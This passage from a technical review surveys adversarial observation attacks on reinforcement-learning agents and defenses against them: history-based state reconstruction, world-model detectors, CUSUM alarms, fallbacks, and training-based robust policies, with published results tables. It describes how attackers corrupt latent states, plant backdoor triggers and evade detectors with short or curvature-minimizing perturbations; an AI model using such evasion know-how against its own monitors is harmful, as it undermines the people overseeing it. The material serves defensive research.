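Here ε̂ measures how coarsely the network groups observations, and E_ζ, E_φ and E_θ are the errors in the learned metric, rewards and transitions. The theorem requires C_s ≥ γ and C_r + C_s < 1. With γ = 0.99, C_r must be below 0.01, which makes the factor multiplying the transition error at least 7.9 million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds 100, and the bound is informative only if the transition error is below about 0.00001.

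A further theorem states that the gap shrinks to 2ε̂ with enough data. Substituting this into the bound above gives 2ε̂/[C_r(1 − γ)], which is more than 10,000 times as large when γ = 0.99. The gap also shrinks slowly. For a nine-dimensional state, a three-dimensional action and a smoothness parameter of 1, halving the diffusion model's error takes roughly 2²³, or 8 million, times as much data. The theory shows which errors matter but provides no guarantee at realistic sizes.

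Li and colleagues tested CaDiff with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on three simulated robots, hiding either the positions or the velocities in each task. In all six tasks, CaDiff's returns were at least 14% higher than those of plain SAC, at least 29% higher than DMBP's, and more than twice those of DBC, a method that uses bisimulation without denoising. The comparison is not quite fair to DMBP, which Yang and Xu built for complete observations and clean training data. CaDiff took about 210 to 220 milliseconds per training update, compared with 87 for DMBP and 25 for SAC.

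All the perturbations in these tests were zero-mean Gaussian noise, so the results don't show how CaDiff performs against an attacker. When the noise scale rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the best return fell from 214 to 24 on Hopper and from 285 to 34 on Walker2d, both with positions only, but it barely changed on the Ant tasks. The best δ was 1 at the lower noise level and 2 at the higher one, so a designer has to know roughly how strong the noise will be to choose δ well.

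### World models

Much of the 2026 work on this problem concerns world models, which learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. A common design carries a compressed, or latent, state from step to step. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for such models, describes a prior that predicts the latent state from the previous latent state and the last action, and a posterior that also uses the new observation. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the posterior as the agent's belief about the current state. An agent with such a model therefore already reconstructs the state from past observations and actions, but ordinary training does not protect that reconstruction from an attacker.

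The designer can still decide when a new observation may change the latent state. Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, do this for a two-legged robot learning to score goals. Their model corrects its latent state only when the robot observes the ball, and otherwise relies on predictions alone. A defender could similarly ignore a suspicious sensor and rely on predictions. In the simple model above, ignoring the sensor sets g to 0, so the prediction error grows by m at every step and the agent can't do this for long.

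Attackers can also target the latent state. One attack in *ARB4WM* alters the image to push the latent state away from its correct value, and another increases the disagreement between prior and posterior. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that the resulting loss of control doesn't show how much of the damage passes through the corrupted state. This matters because damage to the state can persist after the attack ends. The same survey reports that when an attacker removes the trigger of a planted backdoor, the aftereffects differ between a model with a recurrent state and one that reads a limited number of recent observations. A false reading stops affecting the second model once it leaves the window of recent observations, but its effect on a recurrent state has no fixed end.

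Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, prove that a predictor cannot always correct errors made by the encoder, the network that turns images into latent states. Their attack changes an image slightly so that the encoder gives it the latent state of a different scene. Suppose that slightly altered images of two scenes get the same latent state, and that some action leads to different results in the two scenes. A predictor that receives only this latent state and the action must make the same prediction for both, so it is wrong for at least one, however robustly it was trained. Adversarial training of the encoder improved robustness in all four families of world models they tested. The theorem does not rule out help from history, because a model that also carries forward earlier estimates has other evidence about which scene is real, although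 that evidence is only as reliable as those estimates.

### Signs of failure

Drift is the easiest failure to measure in a simulator. The designer runs the reconstruction without an attacker and plots the distance between the reconstructed and true states over the episode. The distance should level off after a few steps. If it keeps rising, ρ is near or above 1, as with DMBP trained at M = 1. Short episodes can hide drift, as can tests that restart the history from the true state.

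Slow recovery appears after a real disturbance, such as someone pushing a robot. The robot's readings suddenly disagree with the prediction, and a reconstruction that gives readings little weight will treat the push as noise. The designer can test this by pushing the simulated robot and counting the steps until the error has halved. Seven steps would mean that ρ is about 0.9. A push and an attack look the same on a single reading, which is also a difficulty for detectors that raise an alarm when an observation differs from a predicted frame.

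The designer can test for a corrupted history by attacking for ten steps, stopping, and measuring how long the estimates and actions stay wrong. This recovery time can't be measured from returns averaged over attacks that never stop.

*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) offers a possible remedy for models that predict a robot's surroundings and choose its actions. When the robot fails, the method looks for an earlier moment that matches both the progress of the task and what the cameras now show. It discards the history after that moment and rebuilds the model's internal state by replaying the rest. The method addresses ordinary failures. Because it relies on recent camera images to choose the moment, an attacker who still controls the cameras could make it keep the corrupted part of the history or discard the sound part.

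## Detecting perturbed observations and acting after an alarm

An agent that can predict its next state can compare the prediction with its sensor readings. A detector raises an alarm when the difference is large or when there are other signs of tampering. An image classifier can respond to an alarm by refusing to classify the image, but a controller usually has to act, because a car keeps moving even if its software doesn't choose an action. The designer therefore has to choose how much evidence should raise an alarm and what the agent should do after one. These choices depend on each other. For example, if the agent's fallback is nearly as good as its normal behavior, false alarms do little harm and the detector can be sensitive.

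### Comparing the observed frame with a predicted one

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (a different group from the one that tested purifiers on shopping pages), gave an early answer to both questions. At each step their agent does the following:

1. A frame-prediction network takes the last few frames and actions and predicts the current frame.
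2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once for the observed frame and once for the predicted frame.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold H.
4. After an alarm, the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise it acts on the observed one.

Suppose the policy assigns three actions the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the predicted frame. If it assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the observed frame, the absolute differences sum to 0.2. If it assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, they sum to 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Because the detector compares action probabilities instead of pixels, a blurry prediction doesn't raise an alarm as long as the policy would act the same way on it. A perturbation that leaves the action probabilities unchanged doesn't raise an alarm either, but it does no harm at that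 step.

The method needs no attacked examples. It assumes that a perturbation designed to fool the policy has little effect on the predictor, even when the recent frames are also perturbed. Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames per game from agents that took a random action 30% of the time, so the data include some of the awkward situations missing from DP-DQN's training trajectories.

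They tested the detector on five Atari games, with an attacker that perturbed half the frames by up to 0.003 per pixel. They measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of successful attacks that raise an alarm. In all five games the detector compared favorably with three detectors designed for image classifiers. One was an autoencoder with nearly the same architecture as the predictor but no action input, so a larger network doesn't explain the difference. In separate tests, the agent kept most of its return when it acted on predicted frames, even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps. The agent did much worse when it took a random action after each alarm.

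The detector depends on an accurate predictor. In Pong, Lin and colleagues compared predictors saved at six points in training, and the more accurate ones made better detectors. They consider the method suitable for games and controlled indoor robotics but hard to extend to open environments. For example, if an enemy enters the screen unpredictably, the predicted frame doesn't contain it, so the two sets of action probabilities differ and the detector raises an alarm. The agent then acts on the predicted frame, which is missing the enemy it needs to react to.

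### Denoising only the suspicious observations

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) separate the detector from the fallback in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*. They keep an already trained policy unchanged and add two recurrent variational autoencoders, which can use earlier observations as well as the latest one.

The detector trains only on normal sequences, so it should reconstruct normal observations well and perturbed ones badly. It raises an alarm when any coordinate of an observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. The denoiser trains to turn perturbed observations into true ones, and after an alarm, the policy acts on its output.

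The denoiser needs perturbed observations to train on, but collecting them by attacking a running robot could damage it. Xiong and colleagues therefore record 10 to 20 million observations per task without an attacker, then compute perturbations for them. They use two kinds of attack that can be computed from recorded observations because they need only the policy and its Q-function. One makes the action differ as much as possible from the normal action, and the other minimizes the Q-value. The tests also include two attacks that the denoiser never trains on. One is a learned attacker like the one Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, and the other plans a sequence of harmful actions and then shows the policy observations that induce them.

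The table gives returns for four of the ten tested policies. PPO and TD3 are the training algorithms. The second column shows the return with the defense but no attack, and its share of the original return. The other columns show the return under attack, first without the defense and then with it.

| Policy | No attack, defended | Action attack | Q-value attack | Learned attacker | Planned attack |
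|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 8935 (91%) | 1770 / 8946 | 1603 / 8471 | 1017 / 8174 | 1802 / 8838 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3201 (100%) | 271 / 2615 | 700 / 3569 | 247 / 3068 | 217 / 2751 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3980 (99%) | 241 / 1785 | 3510 / 4737 | −38 / 1393 | 1582 / 1741 |
| Ant, PPO | 5538 (97%) | −351 / 5404 | −157 / 1042 | 558 / 4574 | 196 / 5497 |

The defense works about as well against the unfamiliar attacks as against the familiar ones. One exception is Ant under the Q-value attack, where the return is low even though the denoiser trained on that attack. The detector missed less than 4% of the perturbed observations there, so the denoised observations are a more likely cause than missed attacks.

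Across all ten policies, the defended agents kept between 91% and 100% of their clean return. Xiong and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it missed almost no attacks, and accepted more false alarms in exchange. At worst, it raised an alarm on 5% of unattacked observations. For the Hopper policy in the table, the detector had no misses under the action attack, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82. This implies a precision of about 0.69, so about three in ten alarms were false. The agent still did well because denoising a normal observation usually changes it very little.

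### Testing the curvature of the policy's loss

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for traces of the optimization that produced the perturbation. Their test uses neither history nor an additional network. For an observation s, let J(s) = −log π(a* | s), where a* is the policy's most likely action at the observation under test. J is small when the policy is confident. The test has four steps:

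1. Compute J(s) and its gradient ∇J(s).
2. Choose a small step η = c × sign(∇J(s)) / ‖∇J(s)‖, where c sets its size.
3. Compute L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η], keeping a* fixed.
4. Raise an alarm if L is more than t standard deviations from its average in an attack-free run.

The bracket in the third step is the value J would have at s + η if J were linear, so L measures how much J curves. For small η, L is about ½ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J.

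To see why an attack should change L, suppose the attacker searches for an observation close to the true state that makes some wrong action likely, by minimizing J for that action plus a penalty for distance. Where this sum reaches a minimum, it can't curve downward in any direction, so if the penalty's curvature is at most c′, J's curvature can't be below −c′. True observations don't come from such a search, so J can curve sharply downward there. In the games that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested, L was mostly negative for true frames and larger for attacked ones. The argument assumes that the attack reaches a minimum, which real attacks often don't.

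The table shows the share of attacked frames that three tests detected when each raised false alarms on 1% of normal frames. Each range covers seven Atari games. The random-noise test is a simpler version that measures how much adding random noise to the frame changes J. The odds test is Roth and colleagues' earlier method for image classifiers.

| Attack | Curvature test | Random-noise test | Odds test |
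|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.99–1.00 | 0.41–0.99 | 0.26–0.91 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 0.91–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 | 0.50–0.93 |
| DeepFool (nearest change of action) | 0.86–1.00 | 0.27–0.94 | 0.23–0.61 |
| Carlini–Wagner (smallest effective change) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.12–0.79 | 0.00–0.12 |
| Elastic net (also favors few pixels) | 0.69–0.94 | 0.21–0.74 | 0.01–0.21 |

The curvature test is weakest against attacks that search for the smallest effective perturbation. In Seaquest, it missed 31% of the frames perturbed by the elastic-net attack. It does even worse when the attack also minimizes L, a problem covered later in the discussion of adaptive attacks.

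The test needs one gradient and two evaluations of the policy per step, and no training on attacks. The value of L can trigger an alarm but, unlike a predicted frame or a denoiser's output, it doesn't indicate what the true state might be, so the designer has to supply a separate fallback.

### World models and other recent detectors

An agent with a world model already has a predictor that can serve as a detector. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, which appeared in its conference version in 2025, use this to detect lasting changes in an environment. Their method compares the model's normal estimate of the latent state, which uses both the history and the current image, with three estimates that leave something out. Let D_history be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal estimate and one from the history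 alone, D_image the same for the image alone, and D_neither the same for an estimate that uses neither. The detector raises an alarm when

D_history + D_image > D_neither.

In a familiar situation, the history or the image alone gives nearly the same estimate as both together, so the left side is small. When the image contradicts the history, D_history grows and triggers the alarm. The designer doesn't have to set a threshold, which would require knowing roughly how large an anomaly to expect.

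On unchanged environments, the method raised false alarms on at most 1% of steps. RIQN, an older detector that predicts each feature of the observation separately, had false-alarm rates of 17% to 43% on four Atari games. Zollicoffer and colleagues also added sensor noise to four simulated control tasks, the closest of their tests to an observation attack. Their detector reacted within four steps on average when the noise was strong, but took 9 to 25 steps when it was weak. RIQN took 2 to 5 steps with weak noise, partly because it raises alarms more readily. A delay of 25 steps may be too long against an attacker who deliberately keeps perturbations small.

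The method can also mistake unfamiliar situations for changed ones. In one gridworld, the agent learned to walk through a door from left to right and never looked back at it. When it later saw the other side of the door, the detector raised an alarm although the door had always looked that way. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

For agents without a world model, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, fit a small network that predicts the change in state from the current state and action. They score each transition by how improbable it is, compare the score with its normal level at the same point in an episode, and average over the last 20 steps. Their original design also included a network that predicted backward in time, but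 this brought no clear benefit, so they recommend the forward network alone. The two-network version takes 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for an older ensemble of prediction networks. A randomly chosen anomalous step scored higher than a normal one 95.8% of the time. The anomalies were sensor and actuator faults and changes in the dynamics, none of them optimized to mislead a policy.

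Some detectors examine why the policy chose its action. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for a simulated drone using Shapley values, which divide responsibility for an output among the inputs. An attack reduced the drone's completion rate on an obstacle course from 97% to 35%. One separately trained detector recognized attacks with 80% accuracy, and a second, faster one did so with 91% accuracy.

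*ARB4WM* provides some newer evidence that attacks change such explanations. Attacks on four world-model agents changed which parts of the image influenced the action, though this analysis covers a single frame of one task. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews constructions in which a tiny change to the input greatly changes the explanation while barely affecting the network's output. Harmless noise could therefore cause false alarms, and an attacker could try to keep the explanation looking normal.

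### Adding up evidence over time

A detector that judges each step separately wastes information when an attack lasts for multiple steps. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) give the example of dust on a camera lens, which causes a run of similar errors instead of random ones. They found that existing detectors, which mostly score the prediction error at each step, failed on errors that were correlated over time. Their own detector looks for patterns in the recent sequence of observations. It raised an alarm in significantly fewer steps when they also accumulated its scores with a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test.

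CUSUM keeps a running total C of suspicious scores. Let zₜ be the detector's score at step t, scaled so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when there is no attack. Starting from C₀ = 0, the total follows

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and the detector raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The slack k makes the total drift back to zero under normal conditions. A common choice, which *Efficacy of Statistical and Artificial Intelligence-based False Information Cyberattack Detection Models* (2021) uses for connected vehicles, is to set k to half the shift one wants to detect and h to five standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, this gives k = 0.5 and h = 5.

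Suppose the scores are −0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.1, 0.8, 1.9 and 1.3. The totals are 0, 0.4, 1.5, 3.1, 3.4, 4.8 and 5.6, so the alarm comes at the seventh step, although no single score is unusually high. The total was last zero at the first step, so the attack is estimated to have begun at the second. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same method to locate the start of an attack in a text prompt. An agent that reconstructs its state from history could use the estimate to decide how much of the history to discard.

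Raising h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. The table shows this for k = 0.5, using a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed scores.

| Threshold h | Average steps between false alarms | Average delay, shift of 1 | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 84 |

Raising h from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, while the delay in detecting a shift of 1 grows by only six steps. A test that checked each score separately, with one false alarm every 940 steps, would take about 52 steps on average to detect the same shift, five times as long as CUSUM. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies CUSUM to gradual attacks on chatbots, cites a proof that no other test has a shorter delay for the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes a switch between two known distributions, but an attacker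 can choose perturbations that fit neither.

CUSUM is less useful against short attacks. With h = 5 and a total of zero, a single perturbed frame raises an alarm only if its score is at least 5.5. If an attacker perturbs one frame, producing a score of 3, and then waits five steps, the total rises by 2.5 and on average falls by the same amount during the wait. A ten-step delay may also be too long for a walking robot, which can fall in less time. The designer can run a one-step test with a high threshold alongside CUSUM to catch large isolated changes.

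The scores also have to stay centered on zero when nothing is wrong. If prediction errors rise toward the end of every episode, the total rises with them and eventually causes a false alarm. RIQN runs a separate CUSUM for each feature of the observation, so it has many chances per step to raise a false alarm, which may partly explain why it raises so many. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) instead introduces AD³, a detector that accumulates evidence by comparing how often each action follows another with the frequencies in normal play. AD³ had perfect precision and recall in 12 of 15 tests on Freeway, but it is designed for attacks that continue throughout the episode.

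### When most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise as many false alarms as correct ones. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the attacker perturbs 10 of them. A detector that catches 95% of attacked steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones produces, on average, 9.5 correct alarms and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 false ones, so about half its alarms are false.

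At the 95% detection rate, the detector of Mittag and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 12.8%, so in the same episode it would raise about 127 false alarms, and only 7% of its alarms would be correct. If the attacker perturbed half the steps instead, as in the tests by Lin and colleagues, 99% of the alarms from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct. Precision measured under frequent attacks therefore doesn't apply when attacks are rare. Accuracy is also misleading when attacks are rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate in this episode. The drone detector's 91% accuracy is thus hard to interpret without knowing how often the attacks occurred.

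The harm from false alarms depends on the fallback. Suppose the agent loses 10 points of return on each attacked step that the detector misses, and f points on each step that it uses the fallback instead of the policy's normal action. Without a detector, the agent loses 100 points over the ten attacked steps. With the first detector, its expected loss is 19.4f points from all the alarms plus 5 points from the missed attacks.

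| Loss per fallback step, f | No detector | 1% false alarms | 12.8% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 73 |
| 2 | 100 | 44 | 277 |
| 6 | 100 | 121 | 822 |

With f = 6, the agent would do better without the detector, even though the fallback is better than the attacked action every time an alarm is correct. In general, if the attacker perturbs a share p of the steps at a cost of d each, the detector catches a share D of them, and the false-alarm rate is F, then the detector improves the return only if

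pD(d − f) > (1 − p)Ff.

This requires f to be below 4.9 for the first detector and below 0.7 for the second. In an episode without an attack, the first detector causes a loss of 10f and prevents none. This calculation assumes that losses at different steps add up. But a mistake at a critical moment can end an episode, so a designer would estimate the losses by simulation.

### What the agent can do after an alarm

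The predicted frame and the denoised observation let the agent continue its task. With other fallbacks, the agent gives up some or all of the task to reduce the danger.

| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a predicted frame | Small if the prediction is accurate | Omits unexpected events; errors build up during a long attack |
| Act on a denoised observation | Small if the denoiser barely changes normal observations | Leaves or adds errors when the attack is unfamiliar or too strong |
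| Stop safely | Loses the rest of the task, or time to restart | Stopping may be dangerous; an attacker can trigger it on purpose |
| Hand over to a person | Takes a person's time and attention | The person reacts too slowly, ignores frequent alarms, or sees the same false image |

Choosing between a predicted frame and a denoised observation is like the earlier choice of how much weight to give a new reading. A designer could lower that weight gradually as the CUSUM total rises instead of switching to the predicted frame at a threshold.

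Nasvytis and colleagues mention parking an autonomous car at the roadside as a response to an alarm. The car can't rely on the sensors that triggered the alarm to find the roadside, so it needs a second sensor or a reliable estimate from before the attack. A drone in flight may have no safe way to stop. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest halting so that an operator can work out how to retrain the agent, but this addresses a permanent change in the environment rather than an attack that may end within a second.

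Stopping and handing over also require far fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 1,000-step episode without an attack almost always contains at least one false alarm. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 63% if false alarms are independent. At 1%, a robot that acts 50 times per second would call for help every two seconds on average. With CUSUM at h = 8, it would call about every six minutes, which is still too often for a person to take every call seriously.

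The designer can combine fallbacks with different thresholds. The agent might denoise when there is slight evidence of an attack, since denoising by mistake does little harm, and stop only when the evidence is strong. Between these thresholds, it could take the pessimistic action over a belief set. CARRL was pessimistic at every step, which lowered its clean return. Being pessimistic only after an alarm would avoid most of that loss.

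### The cost of relying on an alarm

The main benefit of denoising only after an alarm is that most normal observations reach the policy unchanged. DP-DQN-O, which cleans every frame, lost 15% of the clean return in Freeway, although some of that loss may have had other causes. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, nine of the ten policies lost 5% or less.

The saving in computation depends on the detector being much faster than the denoiser. Suppose a diffusion denoiser takes 50 milliseconds and a detector takes 1. With alarms on 1.94% of steps, as in the example above, the average time per step falls from 50 milliseconds to about 2. During a sustained attack, though, every step takes 51 milliseconds. A robot that must act every 20 milliseconds can't use this denoiser, however rarely the alarm sounds, because it would miss its deadline when it needed the defense.

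Xiong and colleagues run their denoiser only after their detector raises an alarm, which probably saves no computation. The two networks are the same size, so running the detector at every step takes about as much computation as running the denoiser at every step. A recurrent denoiser also carries an internal state from one observation to the next, so if it runs only after an alarm, it has to process the earlier observations first.

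The arrangement also makes the detector a single point of failure, because when it misses an attack, the original policy acts on the perturbed observation with no protection. If the detector catches each of ten attacked steps with an independent probability of 95%, it catches all ten only 60% of the time. In a task where one wrong action is fatal, the agent would fail the other 40% of the time. Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a perturbation that passes the detector once will probably pass again in a similar state.

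Like Luu and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the denoiser's largest error. Their theorem applies to an agent that denoises every attacked observation, so it doesn't cover attacks that the detector misses. Denoising every observation covers those attacks but again lowers clean return. The detector can also be combined with a policy trained with a smoothness penalty, so that small perturbations that the detector misses change the action less.

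### Checking the alarm and the fallback

A common test can make detectors look much better than they are. Researchers attack the second part of an episode and check whether the detector's scores are higher there than in the first part, but scores often rise over an episode anyway. Mittag and colleagues found that eight of fifteen detectors tested this way appeared to detect an anomaly in normal episodes. In their earlier experiment, one detector ranked anomalous steps above normal ones 90% of the time by the common method. When they instead compared each score with the score at the same step of a matching clean episode, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

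In a simulator, the designer can run each episode twice from the same starting conditions, with and without the attack, and compare the scores step by step. Runs without an attack also show where false alarms cluster. If they cluster around rare but normal events, such as a new enemy appearing or a robot's foot touching the ground, the detector needs more training data from those events.

The fallback needs a separate test. The designer can force it at random steps of an attack-free episode and measure the loss, which gives f in the calculation above. Forcing it for 10, 50 and 200 consecutive steps shows how long the agent can rely on it. A predicted frame may work well for the first few steps but be useless after 50, so the agent should switch to stopping or another safe behavior before then.

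## Comparing robustness and running cost with training-based defenses

SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR train the policy itself to tolerate perturbed observations instead of adding a detector or a denoiser. Such a policy takes no longer to run than an ordinary one, whereas an agent that infers the true state must do extra computation before every action. In the published Atari results, this extra computation helps mainly when the attack budget is large.

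### Making the comparison fair

Two defenses are comparable only if they use the same policy network, face the same attacks at the same budgets, and run on the same hardware. The comparison must also include clean return, because a policy that ignores its observations is immune to attack but may play badly.

Sun and Zheng's experiments on Pong and Freeway meet most of these conditions. All their agents use the same type of Q-network and face the same three attacks at the same three budgets. They ran everything on one machine with an i9-12900KF processor and an RTX 3090 graphics card.

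The methods were still not trained and tuned alike. Sun and Zheng trained SA-DQN and WocaR themselves for six million frames but used RADIAL models already trained by its inventors. They suggest this may be why RADIAL did better than in an earlier comparison. Their own method, DP-DQN, had the advantage of additional training and of denoiser settings tuned to the test conditions.

The clean returns come from policies trained for a budget of 1/255, which suggests that separate SA-DQN and WocaR policies were trained for the larger budgets. If so, the clean return listed beside a score at 15/255 may come from a different policy, and the policy trained for 15/255 could have a lower clean return than the one listed.

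### Results in Pong and Freeway

In both tables, each group of three numbers gives the average return at budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 15/255. DP-DQN-O uses the full diffusion model, and DP-DQN-F uses a faster, distilled version.

| Pong | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 | −21 / −21 / −21 | −21 / −21 / −21 | −18.2 / −19 / −21 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 / 21 / −20.8 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 18.7 / −20 |
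| WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 19.7 / −21 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 / −19 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 / 19.8 / 19.7 | 19.9 / 19.9 / 19.3 | 19.9 / 19.9 / 19.3 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 20.4 / 20.4 / 18.3 | 20.6 / 20.4 / 21.0 | 18.6 / 20.0 / 18.2 |

| Freeway | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 34 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
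| SA-DQN | 30 | 30 / 30 / 0 | 27.2 / 18.3 / 0 | 20.1 / 9.5 / 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.2 / 31.4 / 21.6 | 29.6 / 19.8 / 21.6 | 24.9 / 12.3 / 21.6 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 21.6 | 33.4 / 32.8 / 21.6 | 33.4 / 33.4 / 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 29.1 / 29 / 28.9 | 29.2 / 28.5 / 28.6 | 28.6 / 28.3 / 28.8 |
| DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.0 / 30.1 / 30.7 | 30.2 / 30.6 / 29.4 | 30.8 / 31.4 / 28.9 |

At the two smaller budgets, the best training-based policy scores at least as well as purification in every column. In Freeway under PGD at 1/255, RADIAL scores 33.4, while the two versions of DP-DQN score 29.1 and 30.0. At 15/255, purification does better. In Pong, all three training-based policies lose almost every point, while DP-DQN scores between 18 and 21.

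The main text of the paper omits RADIAL, whose results appear only in the appendix. Sun and Zheng state there that DP-DQN outperforms all other baselines under a strong attack such as PA-AD. In Freeway under PA-AD at 3/255, DP-DQN-F does beat SA-DQN and WocaR by about 19 points or more, but RADIAL beats DP-DQN-F by 2 points. The advantage of purification in these games therefore depends more on a large perturbation budget than on a strong attack method.

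Each average covers ten episodes, which is enough to establish the larger differences between these particular policies. For example, RADIAL's lead of 3.4 points over DP-DQN-F in Freeway under PGD at 1/255 is about ten times its standard error. But ten episodes are too few to rank the two versions of DP-DQN in Pong under PA-AD at 15/255, where they differ by 1.1 points with a standard error of about 0.6.

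Testing one policy for ten episodes also doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. Other researchers have addressed this by training several times and reporting the median, and the number of runs they needed depended on the algorithm.

A later paper by Sun, Zheng and two colleagues, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, also lists DP-DQN's returns in Freeway under the three attacks, which range from 29.0 to 30.8. Four of the six averages and their standard deviations match the earlier ones exactly, so they probably come from the same runs rather than a replication. The one new pixel-based attack of this type, a version of PA-AD that links each perturbation to the previous one, lowered the return only slightly further, to 28.5 at 15/255.

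### Why the trained policies fail at large budgets

SA-DQN, WocaR and RADIAL penalize a network for being sensitive, which requires estimating how far its Q-values could move if the observation changed within the budget. RADIAL estimates this with interval bound propagation, as do SA-DQN and WocaR in Sun and Zheng's experiments. This technique starts with an interval of possible values for every pixel, computes the smallest and largest value that each unit in the first layer could take, and then uses those intervals to compute the next layer's, continuing to the output.

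The calculation is fast, but it treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both copy the same pixel, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the pixel can range from 221 to 251, the calculation allows one copy to be 221 while the other is 251, so it gives the difference a range of −30 to 30. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

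The intervals for the Q-values can be narrow enough to be informative at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but at 15/255 the best action's interval may overlap all the others even when no perturbation within the budget would change the agent's choice. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, conclude that training with these interval bounds can work only for small budgets.

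Loose bounds can also distort what the network learns, because the surest way to reduce the penalty is to make the Q-values depend less on the observation. In the extreme case, the agent takes the same action whatever it observes.

Each policy is also trained for one budget, and Sun and Zheng report that a policy trained at 1/255 is ineffective against larger attacks. Training at the largest budget from the start doesn't solve this. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that perturbations compound over an episode, so a strong attack during training can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing to learn from, while training against a weak attack leaves it fragile.

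### The score of an agent that ignores the screen

In Freeway, WocaR scores 12.3 under PA-AD at 3/255 but 21.6 at 15/255, even though the larger budget allows a stronger attack. Sun and Zheng found that under large perturbations the agent moves forward all the time. In this game, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and gets a point for each crossing. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back but doesn't end the game, so an agent that always moves forward scores about 21.

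No attack can affect the return of an agent that always takes the same action. This would explain why WocaR scores 21.6, with a standard deviation of 1, under all three attacks at 15/255. RADIAL has the same scores there, so it was probably moving forward all the time too. This failure can look like partial robustness in this game but total collapse in Pong, where an agent that ignores the ball loses 21 points.

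An attacker can force RADIAL's score below 21.6. Wu and Vorobeychik ran four attacks against each policy, some with 1,000 random starting points per frame, and reported the lowest return. In their tests, RADIAL scored 13.4 in Freeway at 15/255, which is lower than it would have scored by ignoring the screen.

The score of an agent that ignores its observations is a useful baseline for any game. A designer can measure it by repeating each action alone for a few episodes. Wu and Vorobeychik left the game CoinRun out of their experiments because repeating a single action did about as well as RADIAL at any budget. In Freeway at a budget of 15/255, DP-DQN scores 28.6 to 30.7 points, and only the excess over the baseline of 21 shows that the agent is still using its observations.

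### A trained policy that withstands large perturbations

Training-based policies don't have to collapse at large budgets. Wu and Vorobeychik trained agents that score 21 in Pong at a budget of 25/255. Their method, called BCL, raises the budget gradually:

1. It starts with a RADIAL policy that can already withstand 3/255.
2. It trains that policy several times against a slightly larger budget, and keeps the result that does best with and without an attack.
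3. It repeats this from the best result until it reaches the target. One version, BCL-MOS, skips any budgets that the policy can already withstand.

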